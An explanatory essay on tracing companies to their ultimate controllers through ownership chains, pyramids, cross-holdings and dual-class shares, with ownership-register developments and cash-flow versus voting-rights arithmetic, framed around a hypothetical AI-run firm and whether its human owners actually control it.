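# Tracing Ultimate Control of Companies Through Ownership Chains, and Its Use for AI-Run Firms

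## What it means to trace a company to its ultimate controller

When other companies hold a company's shares, tracing control means working out who has the power to decide what that company does. An investigator looks up who holds the votes in the company, then who holds the votes in those holders, and continues upward until reaching a person or body that nobody else controls, called the *ultimate controller*. This is usually an individual, a family or a state, but sometimes the search ends at a company with so many small shareholders that none of them controls it. The result depends a good deal on how large a stake has to be before it counts as control, so two careful people can trace the same company to different controllers.

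### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a vote and a claim on profit. Most of the difficulty in tracing arises because an owner's share of the votes can differ from their share of the profit. An owner's *control rights* are the power to decide what the company does, which researchers usually measure by votes. An owner's *cash-flow rights* are their share of the profits, held directly or through other companies. The *wedge* is the gap between an owner's control rights and cash-flow rights in the same company.

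Voting gives shareholders mostly indirect control over a company. In Delaware, for example, where many large American companies incorporate, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. Shareholders choose the directors but have no right to run the business from day to day, as Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, explains. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, but the board generally makes the business decisions.

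Shareholders normally elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote, holders of a majority of the voting shares must attend in person or by proxy (through someone authorised to vote for them), and each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, even if that is less than half. If a company has 1,000 shares and the holders of 600 attend, a candidate with 250 votes wins a seat as long as no rival gets more. A shareholder with a quarter of the votes may therefore well pick the board, provided that the other shares are spread among many holders who don't vote together. Removing a director before the term ends takes a majority of all the voting shares, including those not represented at the meeting, so a shareholder with enough votes to choose directors may not have enough to remove them.

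A shareholder's claim on profit also depends on the board. Shareholders cannot demand a share of this year's earnings; they receive money only when the directors declare a dividend. Until then, the directors may keep the earnings in the business or spend them, which is one reason a person with a large claim on profit but few votes might worry about who holds the other votes.

### Companies that own companies

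The registered owner of a company can be another company because the law treats a company as a legal person that can hold property, including shares. The Delaware Code lets a corporation own shares in any other corporation, domestic or foreign, and vote them. The board of the company that holds the shares runs its affairs, so the board, or an officer answering to it, decides how to vote them. Power passes down a chain of companies because shareholders elect a board, and that board votes in the election of the next board down.

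Such a sequence, in which each entity holds votes in the next, is a *control chain*. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) gives an example from the mid-1990s. The family of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing held 35 per cent of Cheung Kong Holdings, which held 43.9 per cent of Hutchison Whampoa, then the third most valuable company in Hong Kong. The family, at the top of the chain, was the ultimate controller of both companies.

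The Li family's chain is also a *pyramid*, meaning a control chain in which the intermediate companies have outside shareholders. Outsiders owned the other 65 per cent of Cheung Kong, so the family controlled Hutchison Whampoa partly with other people's money. La Porta and colleagues define the term more narrowly, requiring that at least one intermediate company trade on a stock exchange, as Cheung Kong did. If the family had owned all of Cheung Kong, La Porta and colleagues would still have named the family as controller, but they would not have called the structure a pyramid.

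A *cross-holding* is a shareholding that runs back up or across a chain, so that companies own parts of one another. In the same data, Munich Reinsurance was the largest shareholder of the German insurer Allianz, with 25 per cent, and Allianz held 25 per cent of Munich Reinsurance. Following the votes upward from either company leads to the other and then back to the start.

*Dual-class shares* separate votes from money within a single company by giving one class of shares more votes than another. In an early case, four-fifths of the common shares that the car maker Dodge Brothers issued in 1925, and all of its preferred shares, had no vote in electing directors. The investment bank Dillon Read needed 250,001 of the voting shares, an investment of less than $2.25 million, to control the $130 million company (Means, 1931, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*). A more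 recent variant ties the extra votes to the holder instead of the share. Laster, a Delaware judge, describes the charter of the dating-app company Bumble as giving each share one vote, or ten if it belongs to a "Principal Stockholder". The two holders who qualified at the time of the case were the founder and the investment firm Blackstone. A list of who owns how many shares in such a company is not enough to work out who has how many votes.

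An invented chain is easier to work with than any of these, because its facts are complete. A woman named Ana owns 60 per cent of a company called Holding. Holding owns 40 per cent of Middle, and Middle owns 30 per cent of Operator:

Ana → 60% → Holding → 40% → Middle → 30% → Operator

Every share in the three companies has one vote, and a great many small investors hold the remaining shares. Operator is an *AI-run firm*, a legal entity in which AI systems make most of the ordinary business decisions, whoever owns it.

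Ana votes at Holding, where she helps elect the board, and never at an Operator meeting. Holding's board votes its 40 per cent at Middle, and Middle's board votes its 30 per cent at Operator. Tracing rules disagree on questions such as whether 40 per cent and then 30 per cent are enough to carry those elections. Operator's shareholder register would list Middle among hundreds or thousands of other names, but not Ana.

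### From dispersed owners to families and states

The modern study of corporate control began at Columbia University, where the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means investigated who ran the largest American corporations. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), they concluded that investors in such companies had surrendered their wealth to whoever was in control. The investor risked becoming "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

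The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case of dispersed ownership. A committee of the US Congress had looked behind the official list of shareholders and identified the real owner wherever a broker or nominee held a significant block for someone else. Even with those owners identified, the largest single holding at the end of 1929 was 0.34 per cent, and the twenty largest together came to 2.7 per cent. Gardiner Means pointed to the proxy system to explain who chose the directors. A small shareholder could stay away from the shareholders' meeting or sign a form handing the vote to a committee, which the existing management appointed. Management could therefore in effect name its own successors while owning almost none of the company.

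Means then sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them, tracing the chain where one company controlled another. If a company was controlled by a second company with a large minority stake, and managers controlled that second company, he recorded the first company's "immediate" control as minority control and its "ultimate" control as management control. On the ultimate measure, managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies, with 58 per cent of the wealth. Another 21 per cent were controlled through a legal device, such as a pyramid or non-voting shares. Only 11 per cent were at least half owned by one person or a small group. Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies, but he relied on newspaper reports and "street knowledge" for some of the others and described many of the classifications as careful guesses.

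Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, point out that Berle and Means had described legal devices such as pyramids, non-voting shares and voting trusts, but that later finance scholars took from them mainly the picture of the large company with scattered shareholders and no dominant owner. In Means's best example of a pyramid, the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads, with combined assets of more than two billion dollars, through holding companies in which they had invested less than twenty million.

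In the 1990s, La Porta and colleagues revisited the question in 27 wealthy economies instead of one. When a company's large shareholder was another company, they looked up who owned that shareholder, and so on to the top of the chain. Families or the state controlled nearly half of the largest listed firms, and only about a third were widely held, meaning that no shareholder was above the chosen threshold of control. The older picture, in which ownership is separate from control, fitted the United States and Britain far better than Mexico or Italy. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, a survey of the historical literature by Cheffins and Bank, concludes that this separation remains an appropriate reference point for the United States, though the pattern is not uniform.

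The two projects also differ on how to classify a chain when the company at the top has no dominant shareholder. Means treated that company's managers as the ultimate controllers of every company below it. La Porta and colleagues thought the whole chain could equally well be called widely held, since those managers answer to no owner, and they put such firms in a separate category. Share records can't show which is right, because that depends on whether "controller" means an owner or whoever is in fact in charge.

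### Who traces control, and why

Minority investors have the most direct interest in knowing who ultimately controls a company. A person who controls a company but has a small claim on its profits has an incentive to move value out of it. If Ana could decide what Operator did, she might have it sell something cheaply to Holding, where her claim on the profits is much larger, and Operator's outside shareholders would bear most of the loss. Morck and colleagues describe this kind of deal within pyramids. The published version of the 27-country study, *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), calls restraining such expropriation the main agency problem in large companies around the world, ahead of the unaccountable managers who worried Berle and Means.

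Public authorities trace control because people can use a chain of companies to conceal their control and avoid rules that would otherwise apply to them. Tax authorities want to know whether a resident controls a foreign company that is accumulating profits. Sanctions authorities need to find the companies through which a sanctioned person holds assets, because that person could otherwise easily avoid an asset freeze. Anti-money-laundering bodies require banks and other firms to identify a corporate customer's *beneficial owner*, the natural person whom the law treats as ultimately owning or controlling an entity.

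These users do not all need the same kind of answer. An economist can record "the state" or "a widely held bank" as the ultimate controller, but an anti-money-laundering check is meant to identify a human being, on the assumption that the person at the top of the chain makes the decisions that matter.

### Who owns, who may decide and who does decide

AI-run firms raise doubts about that assumption. Lawyers have argued about whether a company could exist with no human owner, but Operator is a more ordinary case, with Ana at the top of the chain alongside small investors. The question in her case is whether a chain that leads to a human shows that a human controls the firm.

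Knowing who owns or runs a company doesn't establish who controls it without further evidence. Economists in 1931 spoke of owners and managers, but Means argued that they needed three concepts, which he called "ownership or interest, control or power, and management or action". He gave the example of a child who inherits a business. The child owns it and has the main interest in how it does, while a guardian has the power to make decisions about it. If the guardian hires someone to run the shop, that person makes the decisions.

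Means also noticed that management consists in doing things, while people hold ownership and power by virtue of their position, whether or not they use them. An owner who does nothing is still an owner, but it would be odd to call someone a manager who had never acted. Since a share register records positions, finding out who manages a company means looking at conduct.

Operator is partly owned, through the chain, by Ana, and many small investors hold stakes at every level. The authority to make decisions rests with Operator's board members and whoever has the votes to elect them. In practice, AI systems make most of the day-to-day business decisions.

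Company law guarantees little about the relation between the board and those systems. In Delaware every director must be a natural person, so if Operator were a Delaware corporation, at least one human would sit on its board. But the board need only direct the management of the business, and it may appoint officers and agents to do the work. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts. That list of sources for reports includes only persons, so an AI system's report fits the provision awkwardly unless an employee presents it or it counts among the company's records. A board could meet four times a year, read what the systems have prepared and approve it all, and it would be hard to say what the human directors had decided.

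They may still have had control. Someone who lets a competent manager run a company may be able to step in, and a quiet board looks the same from outside whether or not it could intervene. Means described such a case. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had been in substantial control of it for years, while the chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart, did much of the work of running it. Rockefeller fell out with Stewart and asked him to resign, but Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's machinery for collecting proxies. Four days before the 1929 election, both sides reportedly claimed majority support. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all the votes outstanding, after an expensive campaign that relied heavily on his personal standing. Means doubted that someone with less prestige could have won with a 15 per cent stake.

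Rockefeller's shareholding was no secret, but nobody could tell from it who would win. Stewart's case is only loosely parallel to that of an AI-run firm, since he was a man fighting for his job with the board behind him. But he was hard to remove because the company depended on a manager who knew the business and ran its machinery, and a company could come to depend on an AI system in the same way. To find out whether Operator has, we would need evidence about what its directors know of the business and what happens when they give an order.

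## Collecting the ownership records and finding the people in them

To judge whether Operator's directors are in charge, an investigator first has to know who elects them. Operator's own register shows ownership only as far as Middle. To get from there to Ana, she needs Middle's register and then Holding's, each from a different company or registry, perhaps in different countries. She can fail at any step, and recording how she failed is nearly as important as recording what she finds.

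### Working upwards, one register at a time

The investigator lists everyone who holds votes in the company and notes how many votes each has, on what date and according to which document. She then does the same for any holder that is itself a company. Some holders are banks or brokers that keep shares in their own names for customers. In those cases she has to find the customers, as the congressional committee did with the Pennsylvania Railroad.

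For the example chain, with invented dates, her finished worksheet might look like this:

| Company | Holder | Votes | Date of the record | The other votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Middle | 30% | 31 March 2026 | Register complete; nobody else above 1% |
| Middle | Holding | 40% | 31 March 2026 | Register complete; nobody else above 1% |
| Holding | Ana | 60% | 31 December 2025 | Register complete; nobody else above 1% |

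The last column is easy to overlook, but omitting it can change the result. If Middle refuses to show its register, the investigator doesn't know who owns Middle. If she leaves a blank, a colleague might take it to mean that thousands of small investors own the company. The colleague would then treat Middle as the top of the chain, a widely held company with no owner above it. Ana would be missing from the record, and nobody would have a reason to keep looking for her.

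Combining records from different dates can do the opposite and create a chain that never existed. Suppose Middle sold all its Operator shares in February, and Ana bought her 60 per cent of Holding in May. Someone who combines a January list for Operator with a June list for Holding will see an unbroken chain from Ana to Operator, although it never existed. The worksheet above has a small problem of this kind, because Holding's record is three months older than the others. Its chain is correct for 31 March only if Ana still held her shares then.

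### Tracing 46,699 listed companies

Collecting the ownership records for one company and finding the people in them mainly takes patience. In *Corporate Control Around the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019) did this for companies on most of the world's larger stock markets, and their account of the data is a good guide to what goes wrong.

They began with Orbis, an ownership database sold by the data company Bureau van Dijk. From it they took data on 46,699 listed companies in 134 countries for 2004 to 2012. Bureau van Dijk compiles Orbis from company reports, stock-exchange releases, websites, news stories and private correspondence. The ownership percentages are meant to measure votes rather than financial stakes, so where a company has both voting and non-voting shares, they refer to the voting ones. If a buyer takes over a company in two equal stages, Orbis shows the buyer with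 50 per cent of the votes after the first and 100 per cent after the second.

Orbis also contained mistakes, including double entries. Suppose Middle held 30 per cent of Operator but was listed twice, as "Middle Ltd" and "Middle Limited", with 30 per cent each time. Anyone adding up the entries would credit it with 60 per cent, a majority. A check that the holdings total no more than 100 per cent would miss the error unless the list also included most of the small investors.

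Far more often, Aminadav and Papaioannou could not trace a listed company to its ultimate controller through the database. This happened for 10,857 companies, equal to 23 per cent of the original list. They searched by hand, gathering information on nearly 7,000 unlisted companies from other data providers, government publications, regulators' reports and local news sites. They found this easier for larger companies in developed and middle-income countries, so the remaining gaps are unlikely to be random.

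Aminadav and Papaioannou ended up with 42,720 companies in 127 countries. Nearly all the companies they dropped had no figure for market value. In 2012, the year with the widest coverage, 46.3 per cent of the 26,843 companies had a shareholder with more than 20 per cent of the votes. In 15.5 per cent of all the companies, that shareholder was a private company whose own controller they could not find. (Their text gives 14.7 per cent, but the categories in their chart add up only with the higher figure.) So even after the manual work, about one in three controlled companies had an unidentified owner behind it. Operator would fall into this group if the investigator traced its ownership as far as Holding and no further.

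These were mostly small companies, with 3.6 per cent of the sample's market value between them, so they matter less for studying the largest corporations than for counting family firms. On average across countries, families controlled 17.5 per cent of listed companies. Aminadav and Papaioannou think that families or individuals also control most of the untraced private companies, and including those doubles the average. They cite earlier research for this assumption, and it seems reasonable, but half of the larger figure then depends on owners whom nobody has identified.

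Other companies are missing from the data entirely. The 2012 sample covers 86.5 per cent of the American stock market by value but only 41 per cent of American listed companies by number, because it leaves out those that trade outside the main exchanges. In India the figures are 92.8 per cent and around 40 per cent. In both countries, the sample is fairly reliable for conclusions about where most of the market's value lies, but not for conclusions about the typical listed company.

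### Deciding who counts as one shareholder

A complete list of shareholders can still give the wrong answer about who controls a company if several of them vote together. Aminadav and Papaioannou assumed that relatives typically do. They used name-matching software and manual checks to sort 63,839 private shareholders into 20,334 families, then added up each family's votes in each company. At BMW, for example, they combined the votes of all the Quandts. They also credited each person with the votes of every company through which that person held shares, as with Bernard Arnault at the luxury-goods group LVMH.

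States needed similar treatment because Orbis classed the Qatar Investment Authority as a government body but not Temasek and Mubadala, the investment vehicles of Singapore and Abu Dhabi. Aminadav and Papaioannou moved all such funds into the government category. Otherwise, companies with the same kind of owner would have had different kinds of controller in the results.

An investigator can make a mistake by listing relatives separately or by grouping them. Suppose the example changes so that Ana holds 35 per cent of Holding and her brother Ben holds 25 per cent. If they always vote together, they control Holding, but an investigator who lists them separately and uses a 50 per cent threshold will conclude that nobody does. If they fell out years ago and Ben now votes with the small investors to keep Ana off the board, an investigator who adds their shares together will report a 60 per cent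 family block that doesn't exist.

Aminadav and Papaioannou acknowledge both risks and choose to group family members together. That is probably the better choice for a study of thousands of companies, since most families aren't in open dispute, but it is a poor reason to assume anything about one particular family. Holding's register would show the same names and numbers whether the siblings were allies or enemies. To tell which they are, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a record of how they voted, a shareholders' agreement or a lawsuit between them. Surnames are also weak evidence of who is related, because two unrelated people can share one and a married daughter may have changed hers.

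### Requiring companies to name their owners

Much of this work would be unnecessary if every company had to report the people at the top of its ownership chain. Many countries now require something like this and keep the reports in a register of beneficial owners.

The international standard is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. FATF tightened it in March 2022. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains that countries must now make sure their authorities can find out who really owns a company, using adequate, accurate and up-to-date information. The company must identify its beneficial owners and supply the information. A public body then keeps it in a register, unless the country has another system that gives the authorities equally quick access. *FATF recommendation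 24*, an analysis by Open Ownership, which promotes such registers, welcomes this as a significant shift towards central registers.

Under the standard, information is adequate if it is enough to identify the person, and up to date if the company reports changes promptly, for example within a month. It is accurate if it has been confirmed against reliable, independent sources, and the check should cover both who the person is and whether they really are the owner. A passport is enough to confirm Ana's identity in a few minutes. It is much harder to establish whether she really owns 60 per cent of Holding, because she may have a private agreement with somebody else about those shares.

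If a bank checking a corporate customer finds no owner, it must ask whether anyone controls the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it identifies the senior managing official, usually the chief executive. The compliance guide *Ultimate Beneficial Ownership* describes this step as a last resort.

Suppose Operator's bank cannot find out who owns Holding and records Operator's chief executive instead. That person may not own any shares, and a board that Middle helped to elect could dismiss them. But the bank's file looks complete because it names a person with a valid passport. Someone who reads it later could easily mistake the chief executive for the owner unless the bank also noted why it chose that name. This fallback also requires a human chief executive, which an AI-run firm may not have.

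### Public registers in late 2026

Britain lets anyone search its register for free. Companies must report their "people with significant control", usually those with a stake of more than 25 per cent, to Companies House, the national registrar. If all three companies in the example were British, an outsider could find Ana in three searches. Operator's entry would name Middle, because an entry can name a British company instead of a person if that company must report its own controllers. Middle's entry would name Holding, and Holding's would name Ana. If Middle were a foreign private company, Operator's entry might name nobody, depending on how the law counts stakes held through other companies.

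For years people could put almost any name on this register. Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identities, and Companies House (2025) warns that controllers who don't may be committing an offence. A year later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90 per cent of live companies had complied.

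By 11 November 2026 Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, 4.54 million of them for people with significant control, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). That was 85.55 per cent of the appointments due, which left about two million overdue. Appointments are roles, not people, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*, so someone who controls five companies is counted five times. In May 2026, halfway through the transition, 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default, according to data that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption obtained for *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*.

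The checks also found errors. ABC Money reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These figures include only errors that an identity check can find, so they are not the register's error rate. If a friend held Ana's 60 per cent for her under a private arrangement, he could honestly verify his own identity, and Holding's entry would still name the wrong person. None of the published figures show how often that happens.

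Penalties have so far been light. In September 2026 a London court fined three people between £80 and £307 for acting as directors without verification. Fines that small are unlikely to deter anyone hiding a valuable company. Companies House also plans to add a note to the public register when someone misses the legal deadline. The note might help tracing more than the fines do, because investigators would know which names nobody has checked.

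In the European Union, an investigator's access to ownership registers depends on who she is. A 2018 directive required member states to open their registers to the general public, but the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, in the joined cases *WM* and *Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. It held that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and personal data protection, and went further than was strictly necessary to combat money laundering. The replacement, Directive 2024/1640, gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, including journalists and civil-society groups that work on money laundering and related crimes. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. The authorities can still consult the registers directly.

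So if Holding were an EU company, a police officer or an investigative reporter could probably find Ana's name in its entry. A small investor in Operator, worried that Operator was selling assets to Holding too cheaply, would have a harder time, even though that investor stands to lose the most from not knowing who is at the top of the chain. This is because the directive ties legitimate interest mainly to money laundering and terrorist financing.

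The United States has largely abandoned its register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, which could share the reports with the authorities and banks but not the public. The requirement took effect in 2024 and applied to nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Courts then blocked and revived it several times around the deadline of 1 January 2025, according to *BOI reporting* in the trucking magazine Land Line. When the Treasury narrowed the rules in March 2025, American companies had filed about 15 million reports, so fewer than half of the companies covered had reported.

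The March 2025 rule exempted all companies formed in the United States, and it let foreign companies leave out their American owners. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. The final rule took effect on 14 August, the day it was published. Major rules normally have to wait 60 days, and Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the exception FinCEN had used to skip that wait did not apply.

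Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that Congress never authorised exempting more than 99.9 per cent of the entities otherwise covered, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. They estimate that fewer than 30,000 companies still have to file, Land Line reports. Two county prosecutors have brought a separate case.

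The Treasury argues mainly that the reports took time and money from millions of law-abiding small businesses. It adds that collecting them indiscriminately would not give investigators highly valuable information. The prosecutors reply, in the complaint that CBS News describes, that nobody can know in advance which companies will need investigating, so the information has to be collected beforehand. Otherwise investigators must subpoena one bank after another to find out who is behind a shell company. These points can both be true, since nearly all the reports would concern companies that no investigator ever looks at. The prosecutors do seem right about how tracing works, because if the ownership chain is not already on record, an owner who expects an investigation has time to rearrange it.

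FinCEN planned to delete the old reports by February 2027, but at the end of November the deletion was not yet settled. The National Archives had proposed a schedule that would allow it, and a bipartisan group of 19 attorneys general filed an objection on 30 November, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction of Millions of Corporate Ownership Records* (2026).

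If Holding were an American company, it would no longer have to tell FinCEN about Ana. If it were a foreign company registered in the United States, it would have to report Ana if she were Brazilian but could leave her out if she were American. Land Line reports that, according to the states, a foreign company can also easily avoid what remains of the rule by doing its American business through a subsidiary formed in the United States, which is exempt.

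American banks must still identify the beneficial owners of their corporate customers, under a separate rule from 2016. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write into that rule an existing concession that spares banks from collecting the information again each time the same customer opens another account. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), welcomes the change because it sees little value in gathering the same information repeatedly. But a customer's owners may change between accounts. If Ana had sold her shares in Holding after it opened its first account, the bank might still have her on file as the owner when it opened its second.

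## Calculating voting rights and cash-flow rights separately

From the registers, the investigator knows that the three stakes between Ana and Operator are 60, 40 and 30 per cent. The investigator uses them to calculate Ana's share of Operator's profits and the share of Operator's votes that Ana can direct. The two calculations differ because each company in the chain passes only part of its money up the chain but casts all of its votes.

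### Multiplying the stakes to find the share of profits

Suppose Operator pays a dividend of $1 million. Middle owns 30 per cent of the shares and receives $300,000. If Middle pays all of that to its own shareholders, Holding gets 40 per cent of it, or $120,000. If Holding does the same, Ana gets 60 per cent of the $120,000, which is $72,000. Her cash-flow rights in Operator are therefore

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.072, or 7.2 per cent.

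Ana receives the $72,000 only if the boards of Middle and Holding both pass the money on.

An owner may also hold stakes in the same company through more than one path. The investigator then multiplies the stakes along each path and adds the results. If Ana bought 5 per cent of Operator in her own name, she would have 5 per cent directly and 7.2 per cent through the chain, or 12.2 per cent in all.

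### Why votes do not shrink in the same way

Holding has 40 of every 100 votes at Middle's annual meeting, and its board casts all 40 the same way rather than splitting them 24 to 16 between Ana and the small investors who own the rest of Holding. Those investors could vote only when Holding elected its board, and Ana's 60 per cent outvoted them. Middle's board likewise casts all of its 30 per cent of the votes at Operator the same way.

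So if Ana controls Holding's board, and Holding controls Middle's, she directs 30 per cent of Operator's votes while owning 7.2 per cent of its profits. Whether Holding's 40 per cent really is enough to control Middle depends on the threshold the investigator chooses. Supposing that it is, Ana's position looks like this:

| Company | Ana's cash-flow rights | Votes Ana directs | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
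| Holding | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Middle | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Operator | 7.2% | 30% | 22.8 points |

Multiplying voting rights along the chain, as with cash-flow rights, works only if each company splits its votes in proportion to its own shareholders' wishes, which companies don't normally do. In this case it would give Ana 7.2 per cent of the votes at Operator and make her look like a modest minority shareholder.

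### Three ways to control a company with little of its capital

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, show that dual-class shares, pyramids and cross-holdings can each make the controller's share of the profits, α, as small as the designer likes. They consider only controllers whom nobody can outvote, which means those with at least half the votes at every level. Ana has less than half the votes at Middle and at Operator, where a rival could in principle gather enough small holdings to outvote her.

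With dual-class shares, separating voting rights from cash-flow rights takes no calculation. The designer attaches all the votes to a fraction α of the shares, gives those to the controller and sells the rest to the public. Real companies seldom separate the two rights so completely. In one sample that Bebchuk and colleagues cite, insiders at dual-class companies held a median of 56.9 per cent of the votes and 24 per cent of the common shares' claim on profits. The separation was greater at the Swedish appliance maker Electrolux, where Investor, the Wallenberg family's main holding company, had about 95 per cent of the votes and less than 7 per cent of the equity.

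For a pyramid, α is the product of the stakes, as in Ana's chain. If the controller owns half of the first company, which owns half of the second, and so on through n companies, then

α = (½)ⁿ.

A controller who owns slightly more than half of the company at each level can outvote everyone else combined all the way down the chain. Her share of the bottom company's profits is about 25 per cent with two layers, about 12.5 per cent with three and less than 1 per cent with seven.

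Cross-holdings are harder to picture. In the simplest case the controller directly owns a fraction s of each of two companies, and each company owns a fraction h of the other. She controls both if s and h together exceed one half, and her share of the profits is

α = s ÷ (1 − h).

If the controller directly owns 11 per cent of each company (s) and each company owns 40 per cent of the other (h), she directs 51 per cent of the votes in each. The dividends on the 40 per cent cross-holdings ultimately belong to the pair's outside owners, including the controller. These owners hold 60 per cent of each company, and she has 11 of those 60 points, so her share of the cash-flow rights (α) is 18.3 per cent. To hold half the votes with an α of 5 per cent, she would need a direct stake of about 2.6 per cent and cross-holdings of about 47.4 per cent.

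We still multiply along each path and add the results, but there are now infinitely many paths. The controller has s directly, s × h through the sister company, s × h² through a path with one more cross-holding, and so on, which adds up to s ÷ (1 − h). Calculating the total for larger webs of companies requires matrix algebra.

The three devices are not equally common. La Porta and colleagues calculated what percentage of a company's capital, at nominal value, someone would have to buy to get 20 per cent of the votes. The average for large companies in the 27 countries they studied was 18.6 per cent, so unequal share classes usually made little difference. There were exceptions, such as the Swedish engineering company ABB, where 4.46 per cent was enough. Pyramids were more widespread, and were used to control 26 per cent of the large companies with a controlling owner. Cross-holdings were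 rare outside a few countries such as Germany and Sweden.

La Porta and colleagues also found that companies used far fewer low-vote shares than the law allowed. They suggest that controllers may keep a larger financial stake than they need for control, to reassure other investors, who would otherwise expect to be cheated.

### Barrick Gold

When owners combine these devices, the result depends on which percentages the investigator multiplies. Peter Munk, the founder of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, was chairman and chief executive of both Barrick and Horsham in the mid-1990s. Horsham was a listed holding company with 16.3 per cent of Barrick's shares and votes. It had more than one class of share, and La Porta and colleagues found that Munk had 79.7 per cent of its votes but only 7.3 per cent of its capital.

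Munk's cash-flow rights in Barrick through Horsham were therefore 0.073 × 0.163, or about 1.2 per cent. If Barrick lost $100 million, his share of the loss by this route would be about $1.2 million. But he controlled all of Horsham's votes in Barrick, 16.3 per cent of the total, because nobody at Horsham could outvote him.

An investigator who used only voting percentages would multiply 79.7 per cent by 16.3 per cent and get 13 per cent, about eleven times the correct figure for cash-flow rights. This mistake is easy to make with a database such as Orbis, whose ownership figures are meant to measure votes. To calculate cash-flow rights, the investigator needs each holder's share of the capital, and may have to get it from the company's annual report.

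The wedge can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, and the two can rank controllers differently. Munk's difference was 15.1 percentage points, smaller than Ana's 22.8 at Operator, but he had nearly 14 percentage points of votes for each point of profit, against about four for Ana. Researchers often use the difference, which can make a controller with a tiny financial stake look less worrying than one with a moderate stake and many more votes.

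La Porta and colleagues thought Munk evidently controlled Barrick, though under their main definition, which requires 20 per cent of the votes, the company counted as widely held.

### The cost of decisions falls on other people

The cash-flow figures show how much Ana would gain if she had Operator sell something cheaply to Holding. Suppose Operator sells Holding a building for $100,000 less than it is worth. Operator's loss costs Ana $7,200 and Holding's gain is worth $60,000 to her, so she gains $52,800 overall. Operator's outside shareholders lose $70,000, Middle's lose $18,000, and Holding's small investors gain $35,200. Economists call this kind of transfer *tunnelling*.

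A wedge can do damage without any such transfer. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a controller choosing between two projects. The worse one brings her a private benefit, something she enjoys and the other shareholders don't, such as business for a company she owns elsewhere. She counts the whole of that benefit but only a fraction α of everything else. It follows that she will pick the worse project whenever

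the better project's extra value is less than ((1 − α) ÷ α) × her extra private benefit.

Suppose the private benefit is 3 per cent of the worse project's value. A controller with half the profits will reject the better project only if it is worth less than 3 per cent more, so the possible loss is small. A controller with a tenth of the profits will reject it unless it is worth at least 27 per cent more. If Ana, with her 7.2 per cent, could make the choice at Operator, the threshold would be nearly 39 per cent. She would turn down a project worth $138 million for one worth $100 million, because her share of the extra $38 million is less than the $3 million private benefit.

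The harm therefore grows much faster than the controller's stake shrinks. The same arithmetic applies to selling assets. If a controller's private benefit from an asset is 5 per cent of its value, she will sell it for 5 per cent above that value when α is one half, but will demand 45 per cent above it when α is one tenth. Bebchuk and colleagues predict that companies of this kind will tend to hoard cash and grow into sprawling conglomerates.

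These are the costs when nothing restrains the controller, but often something does. A family that expects to sell more shares later has a reason to treat investors decently now. Bebchuk and colleagues cite evidence from South Africa that controllers with better reputations tend to hold smaller stakes, presumably because investors trust them even when they own less. The law may also limit what a controller can take. Shareholders who thought Ana was robbing them could also combine to vote her allies off Middle's board, a restraint the model leaves out.

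Lenders also put money into a company without getting votes, but they usually have much stronger protection than minority shareholders. The company must pay lenders before shareholders, and lenders can write conditions into the loan.

Morck and colleagues point to a possible harm outside the company. A family's political influence plausibly depends on how much it controls, so a family that controls far more than it owns may have far more say over laws and regulations than its wealth alone would give it.

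### Does a wider wedge lower a company's value?

If investors expect a controller to exploit the wedge, they should pay less for the shares. In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002) tested this using 1996 data on 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. They left out Japan, financial companies and regulated utilities. For each company, they traced the largest shareholder's votes and cash-flow rights up the chain, then compared these with the market value of the company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. They adjusted for differences in industry, size, age, sales growth and investment.

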